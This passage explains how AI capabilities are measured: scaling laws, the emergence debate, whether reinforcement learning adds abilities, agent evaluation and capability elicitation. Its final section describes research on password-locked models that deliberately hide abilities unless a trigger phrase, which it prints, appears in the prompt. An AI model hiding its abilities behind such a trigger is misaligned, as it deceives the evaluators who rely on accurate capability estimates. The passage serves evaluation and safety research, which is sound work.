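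*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* compares a program that predicted success from the 18 ADeLe demand levels with one that also used propensity estimates. Estimates of the tendency to answer without knowing improved predictions on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions have no answer in the passage provided. Elsewhere, a propensity may make no difference. The models had been deliberately pushed towards these tendencies, so the gain might be smaller for models in ordinary use.

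The finding still affects how to read a score on such a benchmark. Two models may be equally good at finding an answer in a passage, but the one that always gives an answer will fail half the test. As with the biased staff-allocation system, the low score would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. A company that needs a model to report when a document doesn't contain the answer would reasonably choose the other model, unless a line in the system prompt could correct that tendency.

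## How pretraining adds capability, and whether gains come suddenly

During pretraining, a language model learns only to predict the next token of a text. It gets no separate training in arithmetic or translation, yet afterwards it can do some of both.

### Why predicting text produces other abilities

Every prediction has a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50%, 4.6 if it is 1%, and zero if it is 100%. The training algorithm reduces the average loss.

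Suppose a text contains "23 + 34 =". A model that gives equal probability to all 90 two-digit numbers has a loss of about 4.5 on the answer. It could memorise this sum, but the training text contains too many different sums to memorise, so weights that can add will have a lower average loss than weights that only store answers. The training algorithm keeps changes to the weights that improve prediction, and some of those changes produce a general ability, even though nothing in the algorithm refers to addition.

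Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, watched a simple ability, copying, form in small language models. They gave the models a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and checked whether the models supplied the missing one. Nobody set copying as a goal, but it helps a model predict ordinary text, which often repeats names and phrases.

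Baherwani and colleagues compared saved versions of each model from just before and just after it learned the task. In the earlier version, attention (the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones) was nearly uniform. In the later version, one part of the network attended to the previous token and another to the token it needed to copy. When the researchers put the later attention patterns into the earlier version, its performance rose to about the level of the later one, which means the earlier version had lacked little besides those patterns.

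### A law for prediction error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the individual weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because several words can reasonably come next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

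The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth, and halving the penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters. The penalty falls steadily as models grow, but each further reduction of the same size requires adding more parameters than the last.

The formula also helps developers divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. It predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Of this, 0.05 comes from the model's limited size and 0.25 from its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.94, and it beat Gopher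 on a wide range of tasks.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later disputed the fitted values. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. The published formula fitted these runs poorly. For a budget like Chinchilla's, it also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 and their other two methods supported that ratio. Two causes were that the original paper had rounded β too heavily and that the fitting program had stopped too early, the second of which the original team confirmed.

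Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Chinchilla's predicted loss hardly changes, at about 1.97, but the part due to limited data falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The original fit therefore implies that more text could have improved Chinchilla about twice as much as the new fit does. Arguments over method have continued, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the three original methods.

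Even a perfect fit would predict only the average loss over all kinds of text, and a particular ability may barely affect that average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002, so someone watching the average would not notice that the model had learned to add.

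### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It defined an ability as emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

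Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from small models. In one of their examples, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance, which suggests that GPT-3 was too small. If useful abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones could too, and safety tests on smaller models would not predict them.

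Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scoring rule usually creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, like the benchmark that marks ten additions as one question. For a model with accuracy p on each of k independent steps, the chance of that is p^k. With ten steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
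|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The last improvement, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the success rate on a single step the least but raises it on the whole task the most. The first model will seem unable to do the task at all, because it would score exactly zero on a 200-question test about four times in five.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other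 gives full marks if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and none otherwise.

This explains much of the jump, and a developer who measures single steps may be able to anticipate a new ability. But the jump still matters. An accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for her the model becomes useful quite suddenly, even if its accuracy on each digit improved smoothly.

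### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their original paper and thought it incomplete, because some of the jumps they found were on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pursued the question by training more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mix of English and Chinese text and comparing each model's test results with its pretraining loss.

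On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The multiple-choice format can't fully explain this delay, since performance on a multiple-choice reading test improved steadily.

Du and colleagues then replaced right-or-wrong marking on MMLU with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers.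 With four options, a model that always gives 100% to a random one averages 1.5, while a model that gives 25% to each scores 0.75, even though both are only guessing. This weakens another of Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which the jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

A different explanation is that the jumps are partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well and others failing. The share of models that did well rose gradually with size. Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size, so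 they might see a sudden jump at one size or another depending on the seed.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. So on this account, each model really does either learn the method or fail to, while the chance of learning it changes smoothly with size. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern during training. Models of the same size learned to copy at quite different times, and some smaller ones never did, but larger models learned earlier on average.

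Most of this evidence comes from small models. Zhao and colleagues wanted to get closer to real language models without paying for hundreds of full training runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, erased its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others at least 25%. The copies near zero hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the sudden gain was largely in following the format. Someone who distinguishes competence from performance could say that the failing copies may have known more than they showed.

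The dispute has narrowed since 2022. Many of the early examples looked sudden because of the scoring rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but that doesn't explain every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests taking a claim of emergence more seriously when it still holds after changes to the scoring rule, the prompt and the selection of questions.

### Can developers predict what the next model will do?

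Developers would like to train a few small models and use them to predict how a large one will do on particular tasks. To check how often this is possible, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) showed predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to extrapolate, or got worse.

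Small choices by the researchers could also reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on text from C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on computer code. A test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study but an uneven one in another, which set up the test differently and offered fewer answer choices.

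Other results are more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, which removes one source of variation. Instead of fitting a formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier results. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. That average is impressively low, but the error could still be large on the one task a developer is worried about.

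Researchers also disagree about whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that they did, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats this as a general pattern. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in how well they performed tasks. The findings may differ partly because Du and colleagues held the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed. Loss seems to be a good guide to ability within one family of models and a worse one between families.

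So an aggregate like the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise steadily even if performance on individual tasks changes unexpectedly. A safety evaluator therefore has to test the large model itself, because a forecast from smaller ones could fail on the ability that concerns her.

### The choice of training text

The scaling law includes the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), but not the content of the text. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45% of the training text from a collection of web pages and 30% from books, with smaller shares from news, computer code and Wikipedia. These shares weren't proportional to the amount of text available from each source. Code took up the most disk space but made up only 4% of the training text. Training covered Wikipedia more than three times but only about a fifth of the news text.

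The choice of training data affects which abilities grow. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that one team found that starting a model on code made it twelve times better at coding and improved its reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) cites evidence that numerical reasoning depends on how often number words appear in the training text, and that reasoning draws on many scattered documents that show how to carry out a procedure. Zhao and colleagues kept model size fixed in their experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most copies failed when MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, but all 80 did at least roughly as well as guessing once the share passed 20%.

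A model learns a fact much more easily when many people have restated it in different words. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models learned facts from invented biographies. Adding paraphrases of the biographies to the training text raised the share of facts the models could recall from 9.7% to 96.6%. A fact that appears on one web page in one form may therefore be hard for a model to recall.

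Developers can also leave text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for documents related to biological threats. The filter first flags documents that contain suspicious terms, then uses a small language model to select which of those to remove, so that ordinary biology stays in. The second stage used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their data, and that filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than attempts to make a trained model forget. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise warns that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

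Practice at prediction seems to build some general mechanisms in a model that don't depend on human knowledge. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reviews experiments in which models benefited from training on artificial data with no meaning, such as strings that follow the rules of a formal language. In one of them, this data helped a one-billion-parameter model more per token than natural language did. But a model can't learn facts about the world, such as the capital of Kenya, from this kind of data.

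Pretraining therefore supports the comparison with human skill, since both can be expanded. The gains are in the model's weights, as a defender of the stable-property view would expect. But expandability also has a social side, because which gains a model makes depends on what people have written down and which of that writing a developer includes. People have published an enormous amount of code, with explanations and corrections. They have written down much less of what an experienced early-years worker knows about calming a frightened child, and what they have written may leave out how she does it. If a model is better at programming than at advising her trainees, that may be weak evidence of which work takes more skill.

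## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or strengthens existing ones

During pretraining, a model learns from text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from its own answers, which often greatly raises its scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities or only becomes more consistent at what it could already do.

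### One training step

A training step begins with a problem whose answer a program can check. The model attempts the problem several times, writing a separate chain of thought each time. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

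Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula for GRPO, a widely used version of the method. Each answer has an "advantage", which sets how strongly the algorithm pushes its probability up or down:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the answer's reward, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of about 0.38. The algorithm therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer in the group.

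The advantage applies to the whole answer, including the chain of thought, even though the program checks only the final result. A flawed argument that happens to end in the right number therefore gets the same reward as a sound one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in a group of eight only about 8% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially sparse when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

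Reinforcement learning may do more than strengthen abilities the model already has. A model that never solves a hard problem can still earn rewards on easier ones, and because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, the resulting changes may help with the hard one. Developers can also fine-tune the model on worked solutions first, so that some of its attempts succeed.

### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

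To separate new abilities from greater consistency, researchers compare a model before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers therefore collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a correct one:

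pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

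An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely as the base model to succeed on a single attempt. But it will never solve problem 2, while the base model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The base model moves ahead once each model gets eight attempts per problem.

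Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. After training, there were more Minerva problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved nearly every time, but also more that it never solved. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they measured the probability a base model gave to its trained version's answers, and found that it was about as high as for the answers the base model was most likely to write itself. This check used only two competition problems with 16 answers each, which is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

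Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought did much better than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. A student model can learn from solutions it would hardly ever have produced itself, which would explain the result. But this doesn't show how the teacher acquired its abilities, and DeepSeek had trained the teacher with reinforcement learning.

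### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. If base models guess more often than trained ones, pass@k makes the base models look better than they are.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the chains of thought for problems the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 of these on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 had at least one sound chain of thought. On AIME, after leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems the base model had solved. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by luck.

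Wen and colleagues checked far more answers by having a language model judge the reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised its answers.

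This is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of some base models. How far the finding extends is less clear, because Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of models and found little or no advantage on three other benchmarks. The judge was also a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it may give higher marks to reasoning that resembles its own. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its judgments by hand, which makes this bias less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

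They also explain how training that checks only answers can improve reasoning. If sound arguments reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they earn more reward on average. Suppose sound arguments succeed 90% of the time, unsound ones succeed 20% of the time, and 30% of the model's arguments are sound. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound arguments earn more than this on average, so training tends to reinforce them, while unsound ones earn less and tend to be discouraged. But the improvement can be slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

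### Longer training and new combinations

Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, the paper reports new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledges some loss on pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite another team that reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell as training continued, so more training doesn't always help, but they leave open whether much larger runs would eventually take a model past its base. Most research has used models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive, so the findings may not hold for the largest commercial models.

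In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They taught a model invented functions that change a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ttac". Reinforcement learning on such combinations taught the model to work out combinations it hadn't seen, including some with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had none of these effects.

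What models learned from reinforcement learning depended on the training problems. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

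*Select and Improve* (June 2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved substantially if they had already studied worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples they didn't improve at all, even though they could do each part. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' simpler combinations let the model succeed occasionally by chance, while the longer chains produced no successes to reward.

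Even successful training can leave gaps in a model's abilities. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to build expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training, but had lasting trouble with some lopsided structures. A weakness like this wouldn't show up in an overall pass@k score.

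### When better steps make a hard task possible

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities without teaching a model anything new about the hard task. Success rates on separate steps multiply, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden jumps. If training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

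The experiment used four artificial systems of algebra so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. One was a simplified Enigma machine, in which the model adds two sequences of letters position by position, starting again at A after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. Models with up to 12 billion parameters trained only on single operations and were then tested on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

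If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, we can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/128, or roughly 2.3%. The paper treats problems below this rate as out of reach, and problems the model solves at least 12.5% of the time, or an average of once in eight attempts, as feasible. Of the problems that the base models failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% became feasible after training, and the average success rate on those was about 60%.

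This is a large change for someone using the model, but a problem that was "out of reach" for the base model may still be solvable. A base model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would probably fail all 128 attempts, yet it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. The result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model could already produce the solutions, though very rarely.

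It is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practicing single skills doesn't teach a model to combine them. The difference may come from the tasks. Chaining additions is familiar from ordinary arithmetic, so the models may have needed only to do each addition more accurately.

The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost much less. Because the algorithm maximises the average reward, it can weaken one skill when doing so brings larger gains elsewhere.

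### Agents that use tools

An agent can respond to what happened in its last step, so more steps within one attempt may achieve what more separate attempts can't. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each has up to T rounds of interaction.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to answer questions using a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. On 100 of these two-search questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81 when given 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds in each attempt. With one attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, by 36.3% to 33.5%. This reverses the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

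However, the two models differed on only six questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the base model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved.

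Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as attempts increased, on tasks that included programming and database queries. But the lead depended on how many turns the agents had. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on a programming task, with eight attempts:

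| | A quarter of the turns | All the turns |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.8% | 56.8% |
| After standard reinforcement learning | 31.5% | 66.5% |
| After training with varied turn limits | 45.5% | 66.8% |

Zhu and colleagues tested what had improved by putting a smaller base model and its trained version in identical situations and comparing their next actions. On the programming task, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time, but 67.3% of the time when the researchers inserted a mistake first. The training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, which helps only if it has turns left. An agent that moves money or deletes records may not get a chance to correct a mistake, so the higher score could be misleading for that work.

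Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model gave reasonable probabilities to the trained agent's individual actions, but was much less likely to produce a whole successful sequence. As with the five-step algebra problems, a solution can be very unlikely even when each step is plausible. Both agent studies used small models, but they give some reason to think that reinforcement learning adds more to long tasks than to single answers.

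### How the verdict depends on the definition

The findings conflict less than the conclusions people draw from them. Zhai and colleagues say that training expanded what their agent could do, and also that it worked by shifting probability towards strategies the base model already had. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how often a model must succeed before people say that it "can" do something:

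| Change in success rate | If "can" means possible at all | If "can" means at least 12.5% | If "can" means at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 90% | Already able | New ability | New ability |
| 30% to 90% | Already able | Already able | New ability |
| 0.24% to 17% | Already able | New ability | Still unable |
| 1% to 0% | Ability lost | Never able | Never able |

In the earlier example with two problems, if "can" means "possible at all", training removed one ability and added none. At the 12.5% threshold, training made no difference to which problems the model could solve, because both the base model and the trained model could solve only problem 1. At the 90% threshold, training added one ability and removed none.

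Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's abilities as the problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. This definition is too weak to be useful for language models. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so nearly every model could eventually write the answer to nearly every problem, and training could add almost no abilities. Yue and colleagues recognise this, and point out that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Their claim therefore concerns what a model can solve within a limited number of attempts, and a different limit could change the answer.

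The right threshold depends on whether the user can check the results. For a patient who can't tell which of 256 answers about a safe dose is correct, the improvement from 1% to 90% is most of what matters. That improvement would also count as a new ability under Harding and Sharadin's reliability requirement, if no better prompt could have achieved it with the base model.

The way people usually talk about human skill is closer to this stricter standard. If a pianist plays a difficult piece without a mistake once in a hundred tries, and nine times in ten after a year of practice, people say she has learned to play it. They wouldn't usually say she could play it all along, even though she could play every note at the start.

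## How evaluators estimate the most a model can do

When a model repairs a program, an evaluator learns that it can do so under those conditions. When it fails, she learns only that her methods didn't get it to succeed, and another prompt or tool might have. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore try several methods and treat the best result as a lower bound:

capability ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

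where s₁ to sₙ are the model's scores under n methods. If three methods give scores of 20%, 35% and 60%, the model can do at least 60% of the tasks, and a fourth method might show that it can do more.

Even this lower bound can be too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 59% through luck alone. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the best-scoring prompt again on new questions. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can also overestimate a model by dismissing real failures as spurious.

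A prompt can also give a model the ability it is meant to reveal, which is why Harding and Sharadin require that the model "try". In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count only "reasonable" prompts. For translating French words, they allow a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

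### From better prompts to fine-tuning

The easiest method is to write a better prompt, such as one that tells the model to split the task into parts or reason step by step. The evaluator can also add worked examples, though someone has to write them and the model has to process them on every attempt. Giving the model tools such as a command line or a web browser takes more work.

Repeated attempts multiply the computation needed. They also require a way to choose an answer, such as a majority vote or a second model that rates the candidates. Without one, a correct answer among the candidates doesn't show that the system could have picked it out.

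Fine-tuning needs good examples or a way to score answers, and access to the weights or to a service that trains them. But it can work even when nobody has found the right prompt.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the gains from such methods using a common unit. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with computation C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 20. These are some of their estimates:

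| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
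| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technology tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Extra pretraining tends to help with many tasks and a calculator helps with few, so a gain of 26 on one test doesn't make the calculator as useful as 26 times more training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from other papers, most of which were written to promote a new method, and they express little confidence in any single figure. Methods can also be combined. When researchers fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific text and also took a majority vote over many of its answers, the estimated gain was over 2,000 on two mathematics tests and over 6 on two science and technology tests. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear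 how much such combinations could improve a model in total.

The numbers are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so asking them to do so in the prompt may add much less. Even so, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, says that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

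### What evaluators do now

The AI Security Institute has made a checklist of its practices. Its researchers choose a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis to run, and begin with a pilot study. They look for gross failures they can fix, such as misuse of a tool, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They check that test questions haven't leaked into the material they use for elicitation, and record methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

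The institute also considers who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. A novice may never get the performance that a team of specialists gets with the same weights, so the evaluator may need a separate estimate for each kind of attacker.

A checklist can't include methods that people will invent after the evaluation. METR's example protocol (2024) is designed to give a meaningful estimate without being overly conservative, and METR's guide includes advice on allowing for an "elicitation gap" between measured performance and what better methods might achieve. METR has also outlined research that could help set a safety margin for later enhancements. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that developers should introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. It is hard to say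 how large the margin should be because it depends on methods nobody has tried yet.

### Models with a password

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by fine-tuning models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to restore the ability without using the password. They knew from the score with the password how much ability there was to recover, which evaluators of ordinary models never know.

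On tasks that call for a long answer, such as programming or mathematics, one demonstration (a problem with a high-quality answer) was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Recovering it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single letter carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

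Training the models on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored their performance in the others. This often worked even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password.

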